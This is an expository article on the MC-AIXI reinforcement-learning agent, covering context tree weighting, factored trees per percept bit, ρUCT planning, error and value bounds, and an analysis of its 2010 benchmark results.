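The two halves correspond to the two outcomes of the coin flip. If the tree stops at $n$, a single KT estimate covers all the bits there. If it splits, the bits divide into two groups that the tree predicts separately, so their probabilities multiply. Multiplying out all the brackets would give one term for each tree shape, weighted by its prior probability. The computer doesn't have to do this, just as it can calculate $(a+b)(c+d)$ with one multiplication instead of four.

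The value at the root is therefore the exact probability that the full mixture assigns to everything the agent has observed. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves the same identity for alphabets of any size and for a prior that can favour splitting more or less strongly.

A new bit changes the counts along a single path from the root to the bottom, so the computer updates only $D + 1$ nodes. Dividing the new value at the root by the old one gives the probability that the mixture assigned to that bit. The work per bit does not grow with the length of the history, and the agent can create nodes only as it needs them. CTW is attractive for agents largely because it is this fast, and Kim and Lee still chose it as the learning component of a new agent in 2026.

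### A worked example

Veness and colleagues illustrate the context tree with $D = 2$ and the history 1001. The first two bits serve only as initial context, which leaves two bits to predict.

The third bit is 0. The bits before it, latest first, are 0 and 1, so the computer adds a zero to the counts at the root, at node 0 and at node 01. The fourth bit is 1, and the latest two bits before it are both 0, so the computer adds a one at the root, at node 0 and at node 00. No bit has yet followed a 1, and a node without data has probability 1. The weighted probabilities, from the bottom up, are:

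- Nodes 01 and 00 have received one bit each: $P_w = 1/2$ for both.
- Node 0 has received a zero and a one: $P_w = \frac12 \cdot \frac18 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = \frac{3}{16}$.
- Node 1 has received nothing: $P_w = 1$.
- The root has received a zero and a one: $P_w = \frac12 \cdot \frac18 + \frac12 \cdot \frac{3}{16} \cdot 1 = \frac{5}{32}$.

At this depth there are only five shapes, so it is possible to check the result by listing them.

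| Shape of the tree | Code | Prior | Probability of the two bits | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 | 2/5 |
| Splits on the latest bit | 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/10 |
| Splits again if the latest bit is 1 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/10 |
| Splits again if the latest bit is 0 | 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 | 1/5 |
| Splits again in both cases | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 | 1/5 |

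The fifth column adds up to 10/64, which is 5/32 again. The posterior of the single-leaf tree is its share of that total, (4/64) ÷ (10/64) = 2/5. The posterior is lower than the prior of 1/2 because a 0 and a 1 arrived in different contexts, which slightly favors a tree that separates those contexts.

Two bits are very little data, and the weights change much faster when the data has a pattern. Suppose the agent, again with $D = 2$, observes ten bits that strictly alternate between 0 and 1, after two alternating bits of initial context. The single-leaf tree's counts are five zeros and five ones, so it still predicts 1/2. In every tree that splits, the counts are five identical bits after a 0 and five after a 1. The data is therefore 252 times as probable under any of those trees as under the single leaf, and the single leaf's posterior falls to 1/253. The mixture now assigns probability 0.915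 to the alternation continuing at the next bit.

The four trees that split have the same posterior, because in an alternating string the second-latest bit gives no information beyond the latest one. Noisier data would give them different posteriors. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) proves that a tree with unnecessary splits eventually has a lower posterior than the pruned version, provided that at least two of the contexts below the unnecessary split keep occurring. The larger tree has to estimate more probabilities from the same data, so each estimate is a little less accurate.

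Other learning agents of the time committed to a single tree. U-Tree, for example, adds splits according to a statistical test, and Veness and colleagues point out that it can settle early on a poor tree that the test never corrects. CTW avoids this problem because no tree shape's weight ever falls to zero. Small trees dominate the mixture while data are scarce, and larger ones do once enough bits have reached their leaves.

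### Actions, and one tree for each bit

Compression only requires predicting a string, but modeling an environment requires predicting percepts given actions. MC-AIXI therefore adds the bits of each action to the history without updating any counts. The action can still affect which branch of a tree is used for the next prediction, but trees are never scored on how well they predict actions. Otherwise, a tree could gain weight by predicting the agent's own habits, which are not evidence about the environment.

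With this change, the value at the root is the kind of mixture of environments that AIXI's theory requires. The 2010 agent used a single context tree for all the bits of a percept. Veness and colleagues found this to be a drawback because the tree has no direct way to identify which bit of the percept it is predicting.

Suppose that actions, observations and rewards take one bit each, the observation always copies the action, and the reward is always the opposite of the observation. To predict the observation, the tree should repeat the latest bit, which is the action. To predict the reward, it should flip the latest bit, which is the observation. A tree that splits only on the latest bit pools the two cases and assigns probability 1/2 to each possible bit. To separate them reliably, the tree must sometimes use the last four bits. The smallest tree that always does so has eight leaves and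 a code of 15 bits if $D$ is greater than 4.

One remedy would be to treat each complete percept as one symbol of a larger alphabet, but this would prevent the agent from using the structure inside a percept. In the noughts-and-crosses environment, which has 19,683 possible observations, what the agent learned about one board would not help it with another that differs in a single square.

Factored action-conditional CTW (FAC-CTW) solves this by using a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. In the example above, the observation tree and the reward tree each need just one split, and their codes total 6 bits. The tree for each later bit can also use the earlier bits of the same percept, so the bits need not be independent. The tree for the $i$th bit has a maximum depth of $D + i - 1$, so that all the trees reach back to the same point in the history. Pac-Man has 16 observation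 bits and 8 reward bits, so it needs 24 trees.

A model in this class is a combination of tree shapes, one for each percept bit, and its prior weight is the product of their separate weights. The sum over all combinations is therefore a product of ordinary CTW sums, which the computer can update one tree at a time. The factored mixture is as exact as the original, and computing it takes time proportional to $D$ times the number of percept bits.

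### How fast the predictions improve

Not knowing the tree in advance makes the mixture's predictions worse for a while. In an example from Willems and colleagues, the three-leaf tree described earlier, with its correct probabilities, gives the string 0110100 a probability of about 0.0060 when it follows 010. CTW with $D = 3$, which is given neither the tree's shape nor its probabilities, gives the string 95/32768, or about 0.0029. That is a little less than half the tree's probability, a loss of about one bit. Their theorem guarantees a loss of less than 10 bits in this case, with 5 for the code length of the shape and about 4.8 for the three unknown probabilities.

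Veness and colleagues prove a related bound for agents, which holds for any environment class with a countable number of members. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\xi$ the mixture, and $h_k$ the history before cycle $k$. Then for any sequence of actions,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{e_k}\big(\mu(e_k \mid h_k a_k) - \xi(e_k \mid h_k a_k)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}} \big\{ -\ln w(\rho) + \mathrm{KL}_n(\mu \,\|\, \rho) \big\}.$$

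The left-hand side is the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over all possible percepts and the first $n$ cycles. The term $-\ln w(\rho)$ on the right is a penalty that grows as the prior weight of the model $\rho$ shrinks. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\rho$ give to the first $n$ percepts. It is zero if $\rho$ matches $\mu$ and grows as their predictions differ. The bound holds for every model in the class, so the model that minimises the sum gives the tightest bound, even if the agent never finds that model.

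The proof starts from the fact that the mixture $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, so it assigns any string at least $w(\rho)$ times the probability that $\rho$ assigns. The expected log-ratio between $\mu$ and $\xi$ therefore exceeds the one between $\mu$ and $\rho$ by at most $-\ln w(\rho)$. The log-ratio for the whole string is the sum of the log-ratios for the separate cycles, and in each cycle the expected log-ratio is at least the squared error.

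AIXI's class contains the true environment if that environment is computable. The divergence is then zero and the prior term is $K(\mu)\ln 2$, which is the bound on AIXI's errors given earlier. For MC-AIXI, the divergence is not zero even in favourable cases. A real environment might follow a tree with fixed probabilities at its leaves, but the trees in MC-AIXI's class have KT estimates there, which keep changing as data arrive. A tree in the class with the right shape is therefore close to the true environment but not equal to it.

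Veness and colleagues use the result on KT estimates to show that this divergence grows slowly. Suppose that the truth consists of one fixed tree for each of the $k$ percept bits, and that tree $j$ has $L_j$ leaves and a code of $\Gamma_j$ bits. Combining the two results gives

$$\text{total expected squared error} \;\le\; \ln 2 \,\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big[\Gamma_j + L_j\,\gamma\Big(\frac{n}{L_j}\Big)\Big], \qquad \gamma(z) = \tfrac12\log_2 z + 1 \ \text{ for } z \ge 1,$$

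with $\gamma(z) = z$ for smaller $z$. If the percept is a single bit that follows the three-leaf tree, and $D = 3$, the total is at most about 14 over the first 1,000 cycles and about 25 over the first million. The average error per cycle is therefore below 0.015 in the first case and below 0.00003 in the second.

The result applies to every stationary environment with bounded memory, provided that $D$ is large enough. Bounded memory means that the next percept depends only on the current action and a fixed number of the latest cycles, and stationary means that this dependence never changes. Any such environment is equivalent to a set of sufficiently deep trees with fixed probabilities, so the total error grows as $\log n$ and the average error per cycle falls as $(\log n)/n$. These environments include the Markov decision processes of standard reinforcement learning.

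The bound depends much more on the number of leaves than on the number of cycles. It is hundreds of times higher for a tree with a thousand leaves than for a tree with three, because the agent must learn the probability at each leaf from the bits that reach it. If no tree of depth $D$ can match the environment, the divergence may grow in proportion to $n$, in which case the bound does not rule out errors that continue forever.

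### From predictions to values

An agent chooses actions by their value, so accurate prediction is useful only if it leads to accurate estimates of value. Veness and colleagues prove this too. Let $v_\xi(\pi, h_t)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ after history $h_t$ according to the mixture, and $v_\mu(\pi, h_t)$ its true value. The agent lives for $b$ cycles and never plans more than $H$ cycles ahead, and rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. If the true environment consists of fixed trees as before, then

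$$\sum_{t=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(v_\xi(\pi, h_t) - v_\mu(\pi, h_t)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; 2H^3 r_{\max}^2 \sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big[\Gamma_j + L_j\,\gamma\Big(\frac{b}{L_j}\Big)\Big].$$

The sum on the right is the same as in the prediction bound, with the lifetime $b$ in place of $n$. A value adds up as many as $H$ rewards, so an error in the predicted probabilities can change it by up to $H r_{\max}$ times as much, and squaring this gives the first two powers of $H$ in the factor $H^3$. The third appears because the prediction for any one cycle affects the values calculated in as many as $H$ cycles. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the bound by eight.

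For the three-leaf tree, the horizon is 4 and each reward is at most 1, so no value can exceed 4. Over a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, the theorem allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 1.6, so it guarantees very little. Over a million cycles, the bound falls to about 0.07. The theorem shows that the estimates converge, but its bound may be too loose to be useful for a short experiment.

The bound holds for any fixed policy, including the one that expectimax would choose with the tree mixture. But it compares values only on the history that the policy itself produces. It is therefore an on-policy guarantee like AIXI's, and the pessimist at the two levers would satisfy it perfectly. The theorem also applies to exact values under the mixture, which MC-AIXI's planner only estimates.

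### The agent's formula beside AIXI's

The effect of the new class is easiest to see in the last sum of AIXI's formula. Written over probabilistic environments, that sum is

$$\sum_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}_U} 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:t+m-1} \mid a_{1:t+m-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_U$ is AIXI's class. With exact planning, an agent that learns by FAC-CTW would keep the rest of the formula, with its maxima, averages and rewards, and use a different last sum:

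$$\sum_{M} 2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(e_{1:t+m-1} \mid M, a_{1:t+m-1})$$

Here $M$ runs over all combinations of tree shapes, one for each percept bit, and $\Gamma(M)$ is the total length of their codes. The sum is now over trees instead of computable environments, and code length replaces Kolmogorov complexity. The agent is still Bayesian and still favours simplicity, but even with exact planning, it would be Bayes-optimal only relative to a much narrower mixture. Researchers have since tried larger classes within the same formula, and *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) lists several of them.

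The change of prior matters even for environments that remain in the class. For example, a source of bits might copy the bit from 20 places back nine times out of ten and give the opposite bit otherwise. A program for this rule takes a line or two, so AIXI's prior gives it substantial weight. A prediction suffix tree has to read the history backwards from the latest bit, so it can represent the rule only by also splitting on all 19 bits in between. The tree has $2^{20}$ leaves, more than a million, each holding either 0.9 or 0.1. With $D = 20$, its code is also more than a million bits long.

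The agent cannot use what it learns at one leaf to make predictions at another, so it would have to learn the same rule about a million times. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that an environment that needs a large tree would require "prohibitive amounts of experience", and they don't expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

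## How does it plan, and in what sense are learning and planning separate?

MC-AIXI's context trees give the probability of any percept after any history, and the planner uses those probabilities to choose an action. Exact expectimax would find the best action given those probabilities, but the number of futures it has to evaluate grows exponentially with the horizon.

The cheese maze, one of the agent's test environments, shows how large an exhaustive search would be. A mouse moves up, down, left or right through a small maze. It gains 10 for finding the cheese, loses 10 for hitting a wall and loses 1 for moving into an empty cell, and it can sense only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. Actions take 2 bits, observations 4 and rewards 5, so each cycle allows $2^{11} = 2048$ combinations of action and percept. With a horizon of 8 cycles, there are $2048^8$ possible futures, or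 about $3 \times 10^{26}$. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about ten billion years to choose one move.

Most of these futures could never happen in the maze, where rewards take only three of 32 possible values. But a KT estimate never reaches 0, so the agent's mixture gives some probability to all 512 percepts, and exact expectimax could not skip any of them. Veness and colleagues therefore sample percepts from the model instead of enumerating them. In the cheese maze, their agent simulated 500 futures before each move.

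### One simulation in four phases

The sampling algorithm, ρUCT, extends UCT, a search method that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 and that proved successful in computer Go. UCT searches through the states of a known kind of environment. ρUCT uses whole histories in place of states, so it can work with any environment model. The ρ in its name stands for that model.

The search builds a tree of possible futures in memory. Decision nodes, where the agent would choose an action, alternate with chance nodes, where the model would supply a percept. Each node stands for one history and stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and the average reward that followed. A simulation has four phases:

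1. Selection: the search starts at the present and moves down the existing tree. At each decision node it picks an action with the formula below, and at each chance node it samples a percept from the model, one bit at a time.
2. Expansion: when a sampled percept leads to a history that is not yet in the tree, the search adds a node for it.
3. Simulation: from the new node onwards, the search picks actions at random and keeps sampling percepts until it reaches the horizon. This part of the path is called a rollout.
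4. Backpropagation: the search goes back up the path, adding one to each node's count and updating its average with the reward collected from that point on.

The formula for choosing an action at history $h$ is

$$\arg\max_{a}\left[\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\,\right]$$

where $T(h)$ is the number of visits to $h$, $T(ha)$ is the number of times the search then chose action $a$, and $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward that followed. Here $m$ is the number of cycles left before the horizon, and each reward lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the lowest reward is 0, the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and any action that it has never tried at that node goes first.

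Suppose an agent faces two levers that each give a reward of 0 or 1, and its horizon is three cycles. Of the first 100 simulations, 80 began with the left lever and averaged a total reward of 1.71, and 20 began with the right lever and averaged 1.50. Dividing by 3, the largest possible total, gives 0.57 and 0.50. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes $C = \sqrt2$ as the usual setting. With that value, the scores including the exploration bonus are 0.91 for the left lever and 1.18 for the right, so the next simulation begins with the right lever. With $C = 0.1$, the scores are 0.59 and 0.55, so it begins with the left. Lowering $C$ therefore makes the search tree deeper and narrower.

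The bonus affects only which futures the search simulates. When time runs out, the search returns the action with the highest average, not counting the bonus.

The averages tend to start too low because the random play in rollouts is poor. As the search selects the better actions more often, good play makes up more of each average. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with a suitable $C$, UCT's estimates converge to the exact values, and Veness and colleagues extended the result to ρUCT by treating each history as a state. In the limit the tree reaches the horizon everywhere, so the rollouts no longer affect the estimates, but they still have a large effect with 500 simulations.

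ρUCT works best once the model has learned to predict confidently. Nearly all the probability then falls on a few percepts, so many simulations pass through the same nodes and the tree grows deep. In a very noisy environment, the simulations spread across many different nodes, and the search does little better than trying each first action and continuing at random. ρUCT also treats the model as a black box, which Aslanides and colleagues consider wasteful. For example, a mouse that steps left and then right is back where it began, but ρUCT treats this as a new history and searches it from scratch.

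### Imagined percepts and the context trees

During a simulation, the model has to predict what would follow an imagined history. MC-AIXI does this by adding the imagined percepts to its context trees as if they were real. This changes the counts and therefore the posterior weights of the tree shapes, so the next imagined percept comes from a revised mixture. By the end of the simulation, the trees describe a history $m$ cycles longer than the real one. The program then reverses each update, from the last imagined bit to the first, so the next simulation starts from the agent's actual beliefs. Veness and colleagues also mention that the program could instead modify temporary copies of the affected nodes and discard them afterwards.

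In the cheese maze, where the trees have a depth of about 100, each imagined percept changes about 900 nodes. To choose one move, the agent makes and then reverses about 3.6 million of these node changes.

A variant of the lever example shows the effect of the imagined updates. The agent has learned from thousands of pulls that the old lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. It has never pulled the new lever, so its KT estimate for that lever is 1/2. The horizon is again three cycles.

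With frozen beliefs, every pull of the new lever has an expected reward of 0.5. Trying it once and then using the old lever gives an expected total of 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7, which is less than the 1.8 from using the old lever throughout. With updated beliefs, an imagined reward on the first pull raises the estimate for the new lever to 3/4, and an imagined failure lowers it to 1/4. The agent can therefore plan to pull the new lever as long as it gives a reward each time and switch to the old one after a failure. This plan has an expected total of about 1.86, so the agent tries the new lever.

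In principle, MC-AIXI plans as AIXI does, taking into account how future observations would change its beliefs. Diagrams of the agent can obscure this by showing the model and the planner as two boxes. Given enough computing time, ρUCT would recommend gathering information whenever the mixture implies that doing so would increase the total reward within the horizon.

### Short horizons and random exploration

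The ideal agent would plan for the rest of its life. Even with sampling, this required too much computation, so Veness and colleagues fixed the horizon at 2 to 12 cycles, depending on the environment. It was 2 in Kuhn poker (a game with three cards), 4 in Pac-Man, 8 in the cheese maze and 12 in a four-by-four grid.

An agent with a short horizon finds fewer experiments worthwhile. With a horizon of 4, for example, an agent choosing between the steady lever and the doubtful one would run the test only if it gave the good case a prior weight above 0.2. Aslanides and Everitt (2018), in *AIXI Tutorial Part II*, show a similar effect in a maze with two reward dispensers. Their agent explores efficiently at first but then settles for the worse dispenser, because any benefit from exploring further lies beyond its horizon.

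Veness and colleagues compensated by adding random exploration outside the planner. While learning, the agent ignored the search and took a random action with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$ at cycle $t$. In the cheese maze, $\epsilon$ was 0.999 and $\gamma$ was 0.9999, so almost all the early moves were random, and the probability took about 7,000 cycles to fall to one half. In noughts and crosses, it took about 690,000 cycles. The researchers turned off random exploration when they measured the agent's performance.

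Planned experiments are most useful when the agent knows little, but at that stage the agents in these tests chose most of their actions at random. Later on, many leaves had received a lot of data. If an estimate rests on $n$ real bits, one imagined bit changes it by less than $1/(n+2)$, which is under 0.001 when $n$ is 1,000. The imagined updates therefore probably had little influence on what the tested agents did. Veness and colleagues name the computation required for full Bayesian exploration as one of their agent's two main limitations, along with its restricted environment class.

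### Four meanings of "separate"

Whether learning and planning are separate in MC-AIXI depends on what "separate" means. The table compares MC-AIXI with agents that plan on a single environment model. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. The minimum description length (MDL) agent plans with the environment model that best balances simplicity and fit to the data. BLHT, an agent from the late 1990s, is the most similar of these to MC-AIXI. It also learns prediction suffix trees but uses only the most probable one.

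| Meaning of "separate" | MC-AIXI | Agents that plan on one sampled or best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| Different components predict and search | yes | yes |
| Beliefs stay frozen during planning | no | yes |
| The model learns to predict percepts, whether or not they matter for reward | yes | yes, in these three agents |
| The agent discards the results of each search | almost entirely | depends on the planner |

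Using separate components for learning and planning does no harm by itself, and AIXI's formula has the same division. If the planner is exact and the model takes every imagined percept into account, the two components together are Bayes-optimal. The division also lets a designer replace the context trees with another model and keep ρUCT as it is.

Unlike MC-AIXI, the one-model agents learn only from real percepts. While planning, they treat one environment as certainly true, so simulated percepts cannot change their beliefs. Thompson sampling explores only because its random draws sometimes select an environment that calls for unfamiliar actions. MC-AIXI's simulated percepts have the same probabilities as if it drew one environment from the posterior at the start of each simulation and kept it until the horizon. In effect, it makes a new draw for each of its 500 simulations and chooses the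 action that does best on average, whereas Thompson sampling makes one draw and plans only for that environment.

Committing to one environment can save a lot of computing time. Aslanides and colleagues note that if an agent stores its environments as an explicit list, the worst-case computing time for a search with the full mixture is proportional to the length of the list. On a ten-by-ten grid with one candidate environment for each possible reward position, the list has up to 100 entries. The shortcut saves less time in MC-AIXI because context tree weighting already sums over all its trees at once.

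MC-AIXI's model learns to predict percepts without weighting errors by how much they would reduce the agent's reward. In the cheese maze, five bits encode a reward from 0 to 20, with the highest bit worth 16 and the lowest worth 1. Each tree gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to its own bit, so equally bad predictions of these two bits receive the same penalty. Observation bits count just as much, even if they are irrelevant to reward. U-Tree, by contrast, tries to split its tree only where doing so improves the prediction of future reward.

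Veness and colleagues see an advantage in estimating values separately from learning contexts. They contrast MC-AIXI with Active-LZ, an agent based on a data-compression scheme. Active-LZ stores an estimated value for each context and refines it gradually. MC-AIXI's search calculates values afresh, so it can make good decisions as soon as its predictions are good. However, it has to search before every action, whereas U-Tree and Active-LZ can look up a stored estimate.

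The program discards almost all the results of these searches. The basic version of ρUCT clears the whole tree before each new decision. The program can instead keep the branch that matches the action taken and the percept received, and delete the rest. The stored values would be of little use later anyway, because each belongs to one exact history and a history never recurs, so a mouse that returns to a familiar cell has to work out again what to do there. The simulated rewards don't change the context trees either, since the program reverses all updates made during simulation.

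Veness and colleagues tried one exception in a preliminary experiment. They trained another predictor based on context tree weighting on the actions that ρUCT chose, then used its predictions instead of random choices in the rollouts. This improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze, with similar results in other environments.

If an agent plans on a single model and that model is a Markov decision process, it can calculate the best action for every state once and reuse the answers until it changes its model. Whether it does so depends on the planner. Aslanides and colleagues also used ρUCT for Thompson sampling and the MDL agent, so those agents planned from scratch at every step.

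### A guarantee for an idealised version

Veness and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that a Bayesian agent is self-optimising under certain conditions, meaning that its average reward approaches the best possible as its lifespan grows. The agent must plan exactly, with a horizon that covers all its remaining cycles. Its model class must be a countable set of stationary, ergodic environments with bounded memory. An environment with a memory of $n$ cycles is ergodic if some policy makes every possible run of $n$ cycles occur infinitely often with probability 1.

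Ergodicity means that the agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes environments like Heaven and Hell. The proof first treats the latest $n$ cycles as a state, which turns each environment into a finite ergodic Markov decision process. Earlier work had shown that a self-optimising policy exists for such processes. Hutter's theorem then implies that the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimising.

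Veness and colleagues use this theorem and the convergence of ρUCT to argue that MC-AIXI is self-optimising, but they admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem requires a countable class of environments, and MC-AIXI's is uncountable because each KT estimate is a mixture over every probability between 0 and 1. Countability matters because Hutter's proof bounds the product of an environment's prior weight and the agent's loss in that environment. In a continuous mixture, any single environment has a weight of zero, so the bound doesn't limit the loss.

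To make the class countable, Veness and colleagues propose replacing each KT estimate with a mixture over a fine grid of probabilities, which would behave almost identically. They regard an ordinary computer implementation as an approximation to this mixture, because its numerical precision is limited. The theorem would then cover only environments whose probabilities lie exactly on the grid. They leave open whether a similar result holds for continuous mixtures.

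The theorem also does not cover a fixed horizon. The pessimist at the two levers considers only stationary, ergodic environments possible, but with its horizon fixed at five cycles, it never tries the doubtful lever. Random exploration would solve the problem in this example, but not in general, because the probability of a random action in the tests shrank so fast that the expected total number of random actions was finite. In the cheese maze, an agent that ran forever would make about 10,000 random moves on average. If a reward required 20 particular moves in a row, with four choices each time, an agent making 10,000 random moves would almost certainly miss it, since there are about $10^{12}$ possible sequences.

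## How well has MC-AIXI performed?

No theorem covers MC-AIXI as Veness and colleagues ran it, so the evidence that it performs well comes from experiments, mainly those they published in 2010.

### The 2010 tests

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests MC-AIXI on Pac-Man and eight small environments. Two of the small ones are mazes, a row of four cells and a four-by-four grid, in which every cell looks the same, so the agent has to work out its position from its own moves. The cheese maze gives it slightly more information about where it is. In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. It can listen, for a penalty of 1, and learn the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Extended Tiger raises the gold to 30 and adds a chair. Listening helps only while the agent is sitting, and it must stand up before it can open a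 door. The other three are noughts and crosses against a random player, Kuhn poker against an opponent with an equilibrium strategy, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock.

A computer that is given the rules can find the best strategy for most of the small problems with little trouble, but MC-AIXI had to learn the rules from experience. At various points during learning, the researchers switched off random exploration, let the agent play greedily for 5,000 cycles and recorded its average reward.

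MC-AIXI matched or beat both U-Tree and Active-LZ on the small environments. U-Tree did well on most of them, but some of its results are missing because its tests for splitting the tree were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. It has no score for noughts and crosses because it would have to list every possible percept in each cycle. No public version of U-Tree existed, so the researchers wrote their own and tuned it separately for each environment.

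The table shows the resources that MC-AIXI needed for near-optimal play. The last two columns compare its average reward per cycle with that of a simpler planner using the same context trees.

| Environment | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
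| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Four-by-four grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The poker score matches the best possible average against that opponent, which is 1/18, or about 0.056. In their conference paper, Veness and colleagues called this result the most impressive, since the agent knew neither the rules nor the opponent's strategy. It also took a long time to reach, because five million cycles take almost six days even at a tenth of a second per move.

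The agent in the conference paper used a single context tree and needed 50,000 cycles for the cheese maze, twenty times as many as the newer version with a tree for each bit. The gain was not uniform across tasks. The newer agent reached its Tiger result with half the experience but two and a half times as many simulations.

### How much planning did the tests require?

For each possible first action, the one-step planner simulates many futures in which the later actions are random, then picks the first action with the highest average reward. It doesn't build a tree, so it never works out a good second action. With the same model, horizon and number of simulations as ρUCT, it still scored within 0.03 of ρUCT on six of the eight environments.

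Tiger shows why. After one report, the agent is 85% sure which door is safe. Opening that door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than losing 1 to listen again. Once the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by two, the probability is 97% and the expected reward is about 6.7, so the agent should open the door. Comparing immediate rewards is enough to get both decisions right, because the random moves that follow in the simulations lower the estimates for both actions equally. Waiting for a lead of two reports earns about 1.08 per cycle on average, and luck alone can easily shift a 5,000-cycle average by 0.1, so the scores of 1.12 and 1.11 are both as good as optimal.

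Tiger needs many simulations for a different reason. Their random moves keep opening doors, and the resulting gains and losses vary so much that they hide the difference of 5.5 between listening again and opening the door too early. If the one-step planner divides 500 simulations among three actions, the typical error in each average is about 8. With 25,000 simulations, it is a little over 1. Much of the 10.6 seconds per move therefore goes into averaging out noise, so the time is a poor measure of how far ahead the agent has to plan.

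Extended Tiger requires planning a second step. An agent that is sitting down and almost certain where the gold is should stand up, then open the door with the gold. In the one-step planner's simulations, the move after standing is random, so opening a door is as likely to reveal the tiger as the gold and yields −35 on average. Standing up therefore gets a low estimated value, however much the agent knows. An agent that only listened would average −1 per cycle, so the score of −0.97 suggests that this one hardly ever stood up. ρUCT avoids the problem because its search tree soon favours the better door, which raises the estimated value of standing.

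Rock-paper-scissors has a milder version of the same difficulty. The opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, so the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. This earns exactly 0.25 per cycle. The one-step planner has no reason to prefer scissors, because scissors has no immediate advantage and a random next move would not exploit the opponent's habit.

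In the mazes, even a random walk tends to reach the goal sooner if its first step is in the right direction. Veness and colleagues concluded that in their "modest set of test domains" an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The scores are therefore good evidence that context trees can learn small problems with hidden information, but much weaker evidence for ρUCT, whose advantage depends mainly on Extended Tiger.

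### Pac-Man

The Pac-Man test was far larger, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent moved through a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts but could not see the whole maze. Each 16-bit observation encoded adjacent walls, ghosts and food in the agent's line of sight, the smell of food up to four steps away, and whether a power pill was in effect. The agent gained 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and it lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost caught it.

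MC-AIXI's Pac-Man score improved with more experience and more simulations per move. Since nobody knows the optimal score, the researchers judged the agent's play partly by watching it. The agent had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby.

The set-up may explain both weaknesses. The published rewards include none for eating a ghost, so the agent had little incentive to chase one. In an empty corridor, there was often no food within four cycles' reach in either direction, and the agent planned no further ahead than that, so every move that avoided the walls looked equally good. It also couldn't easily keep to a direction out of habit, because its context trees covered only 96 bits, which is less than four cycles of play.

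### Reward during learning

AIXI is designed to maximise reward over its whole life, including the time it spends learning. Greedy evaluation leaves that time out, which is a large omission in these tests. After 2,500 cycles in the cheese maze, the agent's model was good enough for near-optimal play, but under the exploration schedule it would still have made 78% of its next moves at random. In noughts and crosses, the share was still 61% after 500,000 cycles.

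Random exploration loses a lot of reward in Tiger. A random move loses about 30 on average, because two of the three actions open a door. The exploration schedule implies about 9,100 random moves in the first 25,000 cycles, for a total loss of roughly 275,000. At 1.12 per cycle, the agent would need about 245,000 cycles of near-optimal play to make up that loss, about ten times as long as it spent learning.

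Veness and colleagues did not claim that so much exploration was necessary, and less might have worked almost as well. But the published scores don't show how well MC-AIXI balances exploration against collecting reward. They also favour agents that explore heavily, which puts U-Tree at a disadvantage because it made only 5% to 20% of its moves at random while learning. U-Tree may have collected more reward during learning, even where its final score was lower. The agent can also recover from any mistake in these environments. If one of them had contained an inescapable trap, thousands of random moves would probably have led the agent into it.

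In Pac-Man, with 500 simulations per move, the agent's reward was lower during learning than in the greedy tests. The researchers attributed this to the agent's random moves and to its poorer model earlier on.

### Later experiments

Aslanides and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the MC-AIXI tests were the only earlier non-trivial experiments on AIXI. Their own agents kept ρUCT but not the context trees. In a thesis on the same software, Aslanides explains that context tree weighting would have learned too slowly for a demonstration meant to succeed within about a hundred cycles. Their agents' results are therefore evidence about Bayesian learning with ρUCT in general rather than about MC-AIXI as a whole.

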